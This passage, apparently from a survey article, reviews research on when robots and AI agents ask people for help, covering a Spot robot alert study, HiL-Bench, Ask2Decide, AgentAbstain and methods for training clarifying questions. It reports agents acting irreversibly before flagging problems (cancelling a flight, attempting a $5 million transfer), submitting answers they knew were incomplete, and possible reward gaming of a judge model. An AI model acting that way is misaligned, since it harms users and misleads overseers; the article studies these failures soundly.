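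| Learned policy with only the prediction about help | 226.7 | 18.8 | 203.8 | 15.2 |
| Full learned policy | 232.0 | 21.1 | 217.0 | 16.7 |

LinUCB achieved about three-quarters of the full policy's gain in area over the fixed rule when experts helped, and almost 60% when novices did. With novices, predicting whether the robot would recover alone accounted for nearly all the area that the two predictions added. Predicting the effect of help contributed more to progress just after each alert.

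Twenty people then supervised a real four-legged Spot robot outdoors. Each completed three ten-minute sessions in random order: one with no alerts, one with fixed-threshold alerts and one with alerts from the learned policy. Throughout, they also checked whether the robot had correctly labelled objects in its camera images.

| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed thresholds | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
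| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by an intervention and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Seconds from alert to recovery | – | 14.0 | 11.0 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

The learned policy led to significantly more exploration and lower workload than either alternative. Compared with the fixed rule, it mostly eliminated unsuccessful alerts. Multiplying the number of alerts by their success rates gives a drop from about nine to four unsuccessful alerts per session, and from about eight to seven successful ones. The differences in trust and recovery time could be due to chance.

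Workload was highest when the robot never asked for anything. Participants said that without alerts they had to keep watching the robot while checking images. A well-timed request can save a robot's supervisor more attention than it takes, which isn't true for an office worker or a pedestrian.

The outdoor trial compared the learned policy only with the fixed rule, so it can't show that a real robot needs both predictions. LinUCB might have done nearly as well. Most participants were novices, and all supervised one robot on one kind of task. The program also had no information about how busy the operator was with the images, which Nanavati and colleagues' experiments suggest would have been useful. The simulated operators always responded immediately.

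### Choosing a trigger

A robot can also call for help because it expects to fail. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) describes a program that reads a robot controller's internal signals and pauses the robot when a failure score passes a calibrated threshold. The robot then tries a correction suited to the predicted failure, such as moving its gripper sideways before a grasp. In one demonstration, this let the robot put a mug on the right shelf without human help. So a robot that predicts failure should often try a correction before it calls for help.

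A robot also has to recognise failure. Thea's evaluator, the component that judges whether an action worked, was right in 84 of 90 tests on real robots, but in all six errors it classified a failed or unfinished action as a success. A robot that makes this mistake won't call for help, because it has recorded the action as successful.

In *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022), simulated robots that learn tasks by trial and error also learn to avoid situations they can't undo, such as pushing an object off the table, and to call a person when they end up in one. The person resets the scene and answers questions that help the robot find the step where the situation became irreversible. The robot asks whether the situation halfway through the record could still be undone, then repeats the question for the half that contains that step. For 1,000 steps, this takes about ten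 questions instead of 1,000. On difficult object-handling tasks, the robots needed about 100 interventions in 3 million training steps, up to 15 times fewer than earlier methods.

In these experiments, "irreversible" means the robot can't undo the situation but a person can. Nobody can undo throwing away someone's dinner, so a household robot has to ask before it acts.

The triggers lead to different decisions in the fridge example:

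| Situation | Uncertainty | Predicted failure | Irreversibility | Expected usefulness of help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot can't tell which of two shelves the owner prefers, and she hardly cares | Ask | Don't ask | Don't ask | Don't ask |
| It is 95% sure that she doesn't want the food it is about to throw away | Don't ask | Don't ask | Ask | Ask if she is easy to reach |
| The container is stuck, and someone nearby could pull it free | Don't ask | Ask | Don't ask | Ask |
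| The container is stuck, and the only helper is a remote operator who can't make the arm pull any harder | Don't ask | Ask | Don't ask | Don't ask |

Expected usefulness gives the best answer in every row because it compares what will happen with and without help, as the value-of-information calculation does. The other triggers cover parts of that comparison: how likely the robot is to be wrong, whether its current attempt will work, and how bad a mistake would be. But expected usefulness is the hardest to estimate. Jiang and colleagues needed records of many past interventions, and they measured usefulness by the area explored, which wouldn't help a robot decide whether to throw away someone's dinner.

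None of these experiments compares all four triggers on the same robot. Until a household robot has enough records to predict when help will work, its designers could use a conformal threshold for ordinary choices and require the robot to ask before doing anything irreversible.

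## Benchmarks of whether software agents ask when they should

A software agent that needs help can usually still produce something, such as code that runs but does the wrong thing, whereas a robot often gets visibly stuck. Most benchmarks can't detect this problem in software agents, because they supply complete instructions and score only the result. If a fact is missing, an agent that guesses it correctly scores the same as one that asked.

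*EA-Bench* (Wan, Xu and Zhao, 2026) measured how often agents succeed through lucky guesses. The researchers altered office tasks by removing facts, adding distracting ones or introducing contradictions, then checked whether each agent had obtained the facts its answer depended on, from the files or from a simulated user. Across nine models, 22.7% of the successful results on the easier altered tasks depended on something the agent had never confirmed, though an ordinary benchmark would have counted them all as successes.

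### How HiL-Bench hides what an agent needs

Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI, a company that produces data and tests for AI developers, designed *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* to make guessing useless. They took 150 programming tasks and 150 database questions that leading models could already solve, and had specialists plant three to five gaps in each. Of the 1,131 gaps, 42% are missing values. For example, one question asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without saying how quick. Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as one about "countries in the Middle East", and 22% are contradictions, such as a request about northern California schools that names southern ones.

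Each gap has one exact answer, which the agent can't find in its files. Reviewers rejected gaps with a conventional answer, such as retrying three times, because an experienced programmer could guess it. The researchers kept a task only if reference models solved it at most 5% of the time without asking and at least one model solved it about 90% of the time when given all the answers.

Most gaps appear only once the work has started. An agent asked about "overcrowded" schools may not realise that it needs a definition until it has searched the database for one. Claude Opus 4.6 found 11% of the gaps when it had the written question and someone to ask but no access to the database, and 63% when it also had access. An agent therefore can't do well by asking all its questions at the start.

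The agent can read the code or the database's structure, search a store of business definitions and run queries. Its instructions say that a knowledgeable person is available for anything it can't resolve this way. A language model, Llama-3.3-70B, plays this person using a list of the gaps and their answers. If a question targets one specific gap, the model returns the stored answer. It replies "irrelevant question" to anything else, including broad questions. When the researchers compared the model's decisions with human labels, 97% of the questions it accepted were relevant, and it accepted 91% of the relevant ones.

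### Scoring the questions

HiL-Bench scores the questions separately from the finished work, using a measure called Ask-F1:

Precision = relevant questions / all questions asked

Recall = gaps resolved / all gaps

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps. An agent that asks 50 questions and resolves four gaps has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. If it had resolved the same four gaps with five questions, all three figures would be 80%.

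Ask-F1 penalizes questions that don't resolve a gap, but not always sensibly. On a task with five gaps, an agent that asks one good question and stops has a precision of 100% and a recall of 20%. An agent that asks 25 questions and resolves all five gaps has a precision of 20% and a recall of 100%. Both have an Ask-F1 of 33%, but only the second can complete the task. Which one a user would prefer depends on how much the work matters and how busy the user is.

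### What the first models did

Elfeki and colleagues tested four models and counted a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. Averaged over the two kinds of task, the models solved 75% to 89% of tasks when given full information, but only 4% to 24% when they had to decide what to ask.

| Model and kind of task | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 | Questions per task |
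|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex, database | 87% | 5% | 15% | 25% | 19% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, database | 86% | 17% | 23% | 38% | 29% | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 89% | 34% | 60% | 47% | 53% | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 91% | 38% | 62% | 62% | 62% | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, programming | 72% | 3% | 26% | 69% | 36% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, programming | 64% | 2% | 31% | 61% | 38% | 1.8 |
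| Gemini 3.1 Pro, programming | 88% | 7% | 38% | 57% | 42% | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, programming | 69% | 12% | 36% | 28% | 28% | 4.7 |

The drop is partly due to the design, because an agent has to resolve every gap to solve a task. If it had an independent 80% chance of resolving each gap, it would resolve all four gaps in a request only 41% of the time, compared with 80% for a request with one gap. But counting the best of three attempts makes the agents look better, since most users want the first attempt to work.

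Programming was harder than database work for every model. The researchers think this is because models have learned so many common programming practices that a default seems good enough, but they have no default for what a particular company means by "overcrowded".

A language model also classified more than 3,600 failures. The two GPT models mostly failed by acting confidently on wrong beliefs. They seldom noticed that they were missing information, so being able to ask made little difference. In one case, GPT-5.4 Pro was looking for "mentorship" badges but dropped that word and searched for any badge. On database tasks, Gemini often stalled when it couldn't ask. When it could, it went ahead more often but tended to make mistakes in its queries. On programming tasks, asking didn't reduce its stalling in the same way.

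Claude explored at length, using up to five times as much text as the other models, and often recognised that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. Elfeki and colleagues treat this as distinctive of Claude on little evidence. Their 45% figure for this behaviour represents nine of the 20 failures in one category, in runs where the agent could not ask. When agents could ask, the figure was 40% for Claude and 29% to 35% for the other three models.

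### Newer models and different instructions

Scores have risen quickly since then. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard with 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3% and Grok 4.7 with 76.0%. These scores appear to be the share of tasks solved in three attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 is now listed at 38.3% instead of its original 24%, so the old and new results aren't directly comparable. But even 38.3% is less than half the current top score.

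The leading agents therefore solve about as many of these tasks by asking as the first models did with full information. This is strong evidence that models can learn to ask for missing facts. The researchers also found this when they trained a smaller model on the benchmark. The results are weaker evidence that the leading agents ask sparingly, because the share of tasks solved doesn't fall when an agent asks more questions. Two-thirds of the tasks are public, so developers could have trained on them, deliberately or not.

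The program that runs the model also matters. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) ran the benchmark's tasks in commercial coding tools. With default settings, OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, solved 7% of them, and Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, solved 3%. Both tools had a built-in way to ask the user but rarely used it, in some cases because their instructions discouraged questions once coding had begun. The researchers then added a separate tool for asking and rewrote the instructions, which raised Codex to 53% and Claude Code to 15%.

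Different instructions worked for each tool. Telling the agent that it must ask and would otherwise fail raised the number of questions per attempt from 0.5 to 4.7 for Codex, but by only 0.9 for Claude Code. Claude Code improved more when the researchers stopped it from using patterns in the existing code as a reason not to ask.

A company shouldn't copy that last rule, which forbids an agent from inferring anything from the code. The rule works in HiL-Bench because the code never contains the answer to a planted gap. In real projects the code often does contain the missing answer, so an agent following the rule would keep asking programmers about things they had already written down.

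### Ask2Decide: which facts change the plan

HiL-Bench treats all its gaps as equally important, but *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents Ask2Decide, a benchmark that calculates how much each missing fact matters. It has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles or assigning nurses. The agent receives a request and incomplete or outdated records. An "operator", played by a person or a language model, knows what has changed today. The agent can ask the operator questions, run an optimization program called a solver, and submit a plan. If the operator rejects the plan, the agent can revise it twice.

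A plan that can't be carried out has a loss of 1. Any other plan's loss is the fraction by which it falls short of the best one, up to 1. The solver then calculates the regret of not knowing a fact:

Regret = min over plans x of max{loss of x if the fact is false, loss of x if it is true}

The agent picks the plan whose worse outcome is least bad, and the regret is how bad that outcome is. If one plan is best either way, the regret is zero. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend stays the same, so the regret is zero. The true price of maltose changes the best blend, and its regret is 0.093.

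This measure is close to the value of information but needs no probabilities, so it is easier to compute. But a yearly road closure counts as much as a weekly one. A fact's regret also depends on what else the agent knows. In one task, a 25-minute limit on rides has no effect by itself, but its regret is 0.141 once the agent knows the other hidden facts.

Many of the facts that matter have a "twin" that sounds just as important but doesn't affect the plan. For example, vehicle 1's 10:00 return deadline changes the routes, but vehicle 2's 10:40 deadline doesn't. The operator answers only questions about specific objects, so the agent can't ask whether there are any other constraints.

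| Model | Questions per task | First plan unworkable | Final plan unworkable | Learned facts that mattered | Learned twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 42% | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 44% | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 44% | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 58% | 3% | 0% |

When the models received every fact at the start, only 5% to 28% of their plans were unworkable, so most of the failures came from missing information. Before submitting their first plan, the three models that regularly asked questions learned 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the twins. This small preference for facts that mattered disappeared on the 17 larger tasks with exact solutions. GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 11.2 questions per task on these, but learned 37% of the facts that mattered and 39% of the twins.

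The agents already had a solver. They could have used it to compare the best plan with and without a possible change, then asked only about changes that made a difference. Tang and colleagues suggest something similar but haven't tested it. Their tests also left out the strongest current models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, which might do better.

Final plans are much weaker evidence of whether an agent asks when it should. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions, yet it turned 40% of its unworkable first plans into workable ones after they were rejected. An agent can recover this way only if someone checks its plan before the vans leave.

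### Simulated users are too helpful

Tang and colleagues had 19 volunteers play the operator in 79 sessions to find out how people answer. In 43% of their replies to a wrong plan, the volunteers left out the fact that would have corrected it, often saying only that the plan was wrong. A language model given ordinary instructions for playing the operator left it out in 7% of its replies.

This made the agent look worse at planning and better at recovering than it did with people. With the simulated operator, 48.5% of the same agent's first plans were unworkable, compared with 32.9% with people. Of its final plans, 6.1% were unworkable with the simulated operator and 7.6% with people.

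Any test with a simulated user could have this problem. If the simulated user supplies the missing fact every time it rejects a guess, an agent can do well by guessing and waiting to be corrected. If a person only replies "No, that won't work", the agent still has to find the right question. Such tests therefore tend to overrate agents that act first and underrate the ability to ask. Tang and colleagues cite several earlier comparisons with real users, which also found that simulated users cooperate too readily and make agents look more successful.

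A more realistic simulated operator is based on the volunteers' replies. A program first picks a type of response, such as rejecting a plan without explaining why, at the rates observed in people. A language model then selects the relevant facts and writes a short reply. This operator left out the correcting fact 48% of the time, and across 11 measures its behaviour was about half as far from people's as the ordinary simulation's was.

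Replacing the ordinary operator with this one had mixed effects on 24 tasks. Unworkable first plans rose from 14 to 16, but optimal final plans also rose, from 17 to 20. When the agent had all the facts at the start, at most two first plans were unworkable with either operator. A simulated user can therefore support a conclusion based on a difference as large as the one between 14 and two unworkable plans, but not a ranking of two agents a few points apart.

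The volunteers stood in for dispatchers and read the facts from notes, and some had a program that showed them which note a question was about. Someone whose own deliveries depended on the plan might explain more, or might be too busy to reply.

Simulated users can also give answers that the task doesn't support. In *PersonaCUABench*, the computer-use benchmark described at the start, 78% of the simulated users' answers added details that weren't in the task, and 9% contradicted it. Agents that received a contradictory answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the others, so an agent could lose marks for asking a good question.

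Most of these tests also assume that the user has an answer ready. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026) argues that users seldom know their preferences before they see the options. On its travel and shopping tasks, agents identified acceptable plans better by showing the user a few concrete plans than by asking questions. The F1 score was about 10 points higher with each of two models. Similarly, an owner may not be able to say how she wants her fridge arranged until she sees two arrangements.

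### When the agent should hold back

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents refrain from acting when they should. It has 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should go ahead with one task in each pair, while a single change in the other means it should refuse or ask. In one pair, for example, the agent has to write a briefing from the approved 2024 version of a policy, but in the second task the official register lists the 2025 version as the approved one.

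The agent has tools for looking things up, tools for checking whether a step is allowed, and tools that change something, such as sending money. Tasks come in pairs, with one version where the agent should act and one where it should hold back. It gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so always acting and always refusing both score zero, and acting at random scores at most 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%. Gemini was better at going ahead when it should (90.5% of cases, against 76.5% for Claude), while Claude was better at holding back when it should (79.0%, against 65.4% for Gemini).

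Across all the models, agents that completed the first version of a task were no more likely to hold back on the second. They were also no more likely to hold back when the task would change something than when it only required a report. Looking things up wasn't enough to prevent failures. When the problem appeared during the work, 74% of the failures happened after a tool had returned the evidence.

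In the worst cases, the agent acted first and refused afterwards. This happened in only 2.6% of the runs in which the agent should have held back. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other, which would have left the traveller with neither the original flight nor a new one. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account didn't contain enough money.

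AgentAbstain gives a clarifying question the same credit as a flat refusal, and nobody answers the agent's questions. It can therefore show whether an agent stops in time, but not whether it asks well.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) separates asking for a missing fact from asking for permission. Its 156 short scenarios include pairs that differ in one respect, such as whether an agent will move a file to the bin or delete it permanently. Ten models judged whether a proposed action should go ahead, and then carried out some of the same tasks with simulated tools. Every model asked less often when acting than when judging, and one model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Testing only a model's judgement of what an agent should do can therefore greatly overestimate how often the model will check with the user. The wording of the question can also change the result. One model's rate of choosing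 to act varied by 52.5 percentage points across five equivalent formats.

### What counts as a needless question

These benchmarks differ on which questions an agent shouldn't ask. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) defines them unusually clearly. Its agents operate a simulated iPhone with a record of 3,051 things the owner has done. Each missing detail is either evident from that record, such as the owner's usual restaurant, or known only to the owner, such as how many people are coming tonight. A question is needless if its answer is evident from the record, or if it is repeated or irrelevant.

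The best of seven models, Claude Opus 5, asked for only 44% of the details that only the owner knew. Depending on the model, 60% to 77% of questions were necessary. Adding a separate clarification step made agents ask for more of what they needed, but also ask more needless questions. Some agents also guessed some details correctly. Kimi K3 asked for 16% of the details that only the owner knew but satisfied 39% of the requirements that depended on them, even though the designers had tried to choose answers that an agent wouldn't guess.

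| Benchmark | What makes a question needless | Can the agent look things up? | What a needless question costs the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiL-Bench | It doesn't target a planted gap | Yes, but the answers to the gaps aren't there | A lower Ask-F1, but no fewer tasks solved |
| Ask2Decide | The fact wouldn't change the best plan | It has records, but they lack today's facts | Part of a limited number of messages |
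| AgentAbstain | The agent stops to ask when it should act | Yes, and some problems appear only that way | Credit for the whole pair |
| iPrefBench | The record answers it, or it is irrelevant or repeated | It has the owner's full history | Lower precision, but no fewer tasks completed |
| EA-Bench | The agent requests more facts than the minimum needed | Yes, and the benchmark counts those steps too | A worse efficiency score, reported separately |

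EA-Bench comes closest to weighing asking against looking things up, because it compares both with the minimum the task requires. But it doesn't set how many file searches should count as much as one question. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) limits the agent to a fixed number of optional questions per conversation, not counting identity checks and confirmations that company policy requires. This usefully forces the agent to choose what to ask, but the first question still carries no penalty, and optional questions beyond the limit are impossible, whatever the user is doing.

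### What a score leaves out

A benchmark score doesn't show how often an agent will bother people at work, because that depends on how many requests have gaps. Suppose an agent asks in 80% of the tasks where it should and in 10% of those where it shouldn't. If half of its tasks need a question, 89% of its questions are useful. If only one task in 20 needs one, 30% are useful, and its users will probably start ignoring it. Every HiL-Bench task has at least three gaps, so it is a poor guide to how an agent behaves when the instructions are complete.

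The scores also don't measure whether a question was worth the interruption. In the office game described earlier, people became less willing to help as they got busier and as the robot asked more often. None of these benchmarks includes that effect, so an agent could score well even if its questions would soon make people stop answering.

The benchmarks also don't test whether an agent can choose whom to ask. Each provides one person, who has the answer and usually the authority to give it. An office agent may have to choose between a manager who can approve a payment and a colleague who knows what it's for. In a home, the person nearest the robot may be a guest without the authority to answer.

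The benchmarks also don't test a robot's senses. A high HiL-Bench score is good evidence that an agent can notice an undefined term in a database, but almost no evidence that a robot would notice a second container behind the one it was told to throw away. Before relying on an agent, an office or robot maker would need to test the complete system on its own tasks, including many that need no question, with the people who will have to answer the agent's questions.

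## Training experiments with language models

Developers usually train language models in two ways, and both discourage questions. In one, raters compare single replies, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. If someone asks for a curry recipe, the model might reply with a recipe or ask whether the person eats meat. A rater who sees only the request and these two replies will tend to prefer the recipe, because the question hasn't helped anyone yet. In the other, a program checks finished work, such as whether code passes its tests, and rewards success. Asking a question brings no reward by itself, and it wastes a turn if nobody is there to answer. As Elfeki and colleagues point out, neither method penalizes a model for confidently solving the wrong problem.

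### Scoring where the conversation leads

*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) changed how replies are rated by simulating the next turns of the conversation and preferring whichever reply led to the better outcome. Asking whether the person eats meat would then be rated above giving a lamb recipe if the person turned out to be vegetarian. CollabLLM (2025) applied the same idea to longer conversations and also had real people write documents with the trained model.

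This kind of comparison shows only that one reply did better than another. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) object in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that such a yes-or-no signal doesn't measure how much a question helped. Later methods grade the questions more directly. *SpeakRL* (2025) trains a model to separate its questions from its private reasoning and has a second language model grade them. *Reasoning While Asking* (2026) trains a model with a simulated user and a reward that combines several measures. It reports accuracy up to 32.7% higher than strong alternatives, while cutting nearly half the reasoning and unnecessary turns.

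### AskBench: a checklist of what is missing

*When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) uses a checklist to grade the questions a model asks. For its benchmark, AskBench, a language model removes or blurs some details in an ordinary exam question and lists what it changed. In one example, a 65-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure and sudden chest pain becomes "a patient" with chest pain. The checklist includes his age, medical history, the sudden onset and the heart-trace findings. In a second version, the language model keeps the details but adds false claims, which the model being trained has to correct.

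During training, another language model plays the user, reveals only what the question asks for, and scores each message:

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answers too early, when it should still be asking | −2.0 |
| Asks about nothing on the checklist | −0.8 |
| Asks about part of the checklist | +0.8 |
| Asks about the whole checklist | +1.0 |
| Answers correctly on the last turn | +1.0 |
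| Answers wrongly on the last turn | −1.0 |
| Is still asking on the last turn | −2.0 |

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on mathematics and medical questions. On 400 test requests with missing details, its accuracy rose from 33.2% to 61.5%, and it collected every missing detail before answering 67.9% of the time, up from 21.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model, collected every detail 12.4% of the time but still answered 56.7% of the requests correctly, so a model can often guess the right answer on this test without having all the details.

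The trained model also asked when it didn't need to. On a separate set of tasks, the original model had answered every clear request directly, but the trained one did so only 62.5% of the time. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only about eight clear tasks, so this may amount to three needless questions. A second copy, trained to correct false claims, answered half of the clear requests directly. In 46% of the false-claim conversations, it asked at least one more question after everything had been settled. Both copies learned from requests that had something missing or wrong, so they had little practice at recognising a request that was fine.

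On complete medical exam questions, the second copy's score rose from 65.3% to 99.2%, above Gemini's 94.3%. This is hard to believe, because learning to correct a user shouldn't teach a small model that much medicine. The training data may have overlapped with the test, or the model may have learned to give answers that the judge model scores too highly, since the same judge supplied both the rewards and the evaluation. Zhao and colleagues found that other judges gave stable verdicts on final answers, which makes the second explanation less likely, but they acknowledge that they haven't fully audited the judge for bias.

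### Training on HiL-Bench

Elfeki and colleagues used HiL-Bench, their benchmark of tasks with planted gaps, to train the mid-sized open model Qwen3 32B. The model received a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. It also received a final reward equal to the share of the gaps it had asked about, but no reward for solving the task.

Elfeki and colleagues trained one copy of a language model on 120 database tasks and another on 120 programming tasks, then tested each copy on 30 new tasks of the same kind. They report that on database tasks, Ask-F1, the benchmark's score for questions, rose from 18% to 46%, and the share of tasks solved in three attempts rose from 4% to 21%. On programming tasks, Ask-F1 rose from 11% to 24% and the share solved rose from 1% to 7%. These gains amount to about five more database tasks and two more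 programming tasks solved.

The gains partly carried over to the kind of task each copy wasn't trained on. The copy trained only on programming reached an Ask-F1 of 30% on database tasks and solved 12% of them, and the database copy also improved at programming. Elfeki and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it can't resolve alone, rather than learning rules specific to one kind of work.

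The transfer shows that the model learned more than facts about databases. But both kinds of task used the same question tool, the same program answered the questions, and every task had at least three gaps. A model could improve at both just by learning to ask more often and more specifically. Testing the trained copies on the original, complete tasks would help to show whether they had learned to judge when to ask, because a model with that judgement would stop asking when nothing was missing.

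### CIGAsk: what the answer changed

Li, Wu and Meng's method, CIGAsk, doesn't need a checklist. It rewards a question by how much the user's reply helps to predict the right final answer. A frozen copy of the model, which never changes during training, estimates the probability of the right answer twice: once after reading the whole conversation, and once with the user's reply deleted. The reward is

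0.3 × ln(probability with the reply / probability without it)

Training limits the logarithm to between −0.5 and 2. The model also earns a score from 0 to 1 for how closely its final answer matches the right one. A third part of the reward depends on whether the training data labels the request as ambiguous. If the request is ambiguous, the model gains 0.3 for asking about it and loses 0.3 for not asking. If the request is clear, the model loses 0.3 for asking about it and gets 0 for answering directly.

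One request in the data asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward amount", but the table lists figures for 2018 and 2019. The user means 2019. Suppose the frozen copy gives the 2019 figure a probability of 0.4 without a reply and 0.9 once the user has named the year. The targeted question then earns 0.3 × ln(0.9 / 0.4) = 0.24. The other possibilities compare as follows:

| What the model does | Final answer | Effect of the reply | Asking or not | Total |
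|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks which year, then answers correctly | 1.00 | 0.24 | +0.30 | 1.54 |
| Asks for "more context", hears the request repeated, then answers wrongly | 0 | 0 | +0.30 | 0.30 |
| Guesses correctly without asking | 1.00 | – | −0.30 | 0.70 |
| Guesses wrongly without asking | 0 | – | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Gets a request that names the year and answers correctly | 1.00 | – | 0 | 1.00 |
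| Gets a request that names the year, asks anyway, learns nothing and answers correctly | 1.00 | 0 | −0.30 | 0.70 |

Training rescales the middle column separately before combining it with the others, so the totals show only which behaviour earns more reward. A useless question about an ambiguous request still scores higher than a wrong guess, so the method needs the middle column to distinguish good questions from bad ones.

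Li, Wu and Meng tested this by removing parts of the reward, again using Qwen2.5-7B. The test had 1,952 questions about financial tables and text, and GPT-4o simulated a user who knew the intended meaning. Answer scores measure overlap with the right answer.

| Reward during training | Answer score | Answer score after asking | Asked when the request was ambiguous | Asked when it was clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
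| All three parts | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87% | 26% |
| Without the reward for useful replies | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76% | 17% |
| Without the reward for asking or not | 0.736 | 0.733 | 17% | 4% |
| Final answer only | 0.683 | 0.657 | 9% | 4% |

The last row is good evidence that rewarding only the result discourages questions. The model could ask, and asking would often have improved its answer, but it asked about only one ambiguous request in eleven. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers had trained it on about 1,300 sample conversations that included clarification, but after that training alone it never asked.

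When the model in training, rather than the frozen copy, estimated the probabilities, the answer score fell to 0.607 and the model asked about only 23% of ambiguous requests. In that setup, the meaning of the reward shifts as the model changes. These comparisons isolate each part of the method well, but every result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

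The full method still asks questions too often for ordinary use. Out of 100 requests in this dataset, the model would ask questions about 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones, so about six in ten of the requests it asked about wouldn't have needed a question. It asked less often on general-knowledge questions it hadn't trained on, for about 6% of one set and 9% of another.

### Separating two kinds of doubt

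Many developers can't retrain the model they use because they rent it from another company. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, changes only the model's instructions. An agent may have low confidence because the next step is hard or because the request is vague, but only a vague request calls for a clarifying question. Before each action, the agent rates how incomplete the request is, from 0 to 1, and must ask if the rating is 0.5 or more. It then separately rates its confidence in the action.

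Matsnev tested five models on simulated shopping and household tasks, making half of the requests vague, for example by removing a product's colour or the place where an object should go. Averaged over the models, the F1 score for asking about the right tasks was 0.46 on shopping and 0.68 on household work. With a single confidence rating, the scores were 0.18 and 0.39.

Those gains look less impressive beside an agent that always asks, which would have a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 score of 0.67 when half the requests are vague. Accuracy is more informative here. With separate ratings, the models made the right decision about asking in 49% of shopping tasks, no better than chance, and in 68% of household tasks. With the single rating, they did so in 32% and 58%.

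The two sets of instructions also differed in wording. The new ones tell the agent to be "meticulous" about unstated preferences and require it to ask above the threshold, while the old ones only advise it to seek clarification. The stronger wording, rather than the extra ratings, may have produced some of the improvement. Across all the tests, including ones without vague requests, the share of tasks completed fell slightly, from 28.6% with the single rating to 27.0%. Matsnev attributes this to the extra ratings using up reasoning that the task needed.

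### A separate model that asks the questions

In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) leave the agent unchanged and train a second, much smaller model to ask questions on its behalf. After each tool call, this "clarifier" reads the conversation and the tool's result, and either stays silent or asks the user one question. Its reward is the rise in the average log-probability per token of a written description of what the user actually wants.

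In one case, a customer wants to exchange a pair of trainers and put the difference on a gift card. Asking the customer to confirm the new size and colour lowered the average from −3.26 to −3.32, a reward of −0.05. Asking how they wanted to pay raised it from −3.26 to −2.62, a reward of 0.65. Saying nothing always gets a reward of 0, so a question that only repeats known facts tends to score worse than silence, and designers don't have to set a penalty for it.

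The researchers trained the clarifier on simulated retail customers from τ-bench and tested it with five agents. It asked 1.2 questions per task and raised average success from 23.6% to 27.3%, or roughly two more retail tasks out of 115 and three more airline tasks out of 50. An untrained clarifier over four times the size asked 2.6 questions per task and lowered success to 23.0%. At least one of the agents failed mostly for reasons other than missing information, since it succeeded only 18% of the time when the user explained everything at the start, compared with 15.4% when the user didn't.

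The clarifier's instructions forbid questions about anything the agent's tools could retrieve, but the reward doesn't enforce this. A question that elicits an order detail earns a reward if the customer's description of what they want includes that detail, even if the database also holds it. A designer could fix this by adding everything the tools can return to the conversation before calculating the reward, so that questions would earn a reward only for eliciting facts the tools can't return.

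The clarifier also asks questions only after a tool call, which can be too late. In one case, a traveller wanted a cabin upgrade for "up to $600", and it wasn't clear whether that limit applied to the upgrade or the whole trip. The clarifier asked the right question, but the agent had already bought the upgrade.

### Learning when help is worth requesting

Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, treat asking a person and calling a tool as the same kind of decision. They measure how often the agent acted alone when support would have improved the result, which extends the rate of missed questions to include tools. They prove that an agent keeps this rate below a chosen limit with the fewest requests by seeking support whenever the probability that it will help is above some cut-off.

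Nobody knows that probability in advance, so a program outside the agent learns to estimate it. The agent gets support whenever the estimate is above the cut-off. The program also calls for support in a small random sample of cases below the cut-off, because cases where support would have helped would otherwise go undetected. If it samples 5% of these cases and finds one where support helped, that case represents about 20 like it, 19 of which the agent would have handled alone, so the program lowers the cut-off. Each time support helps in a case above the cut-off, the program raises the cut-off slightly. The two adjustments balance when the missed rate is at the limit.

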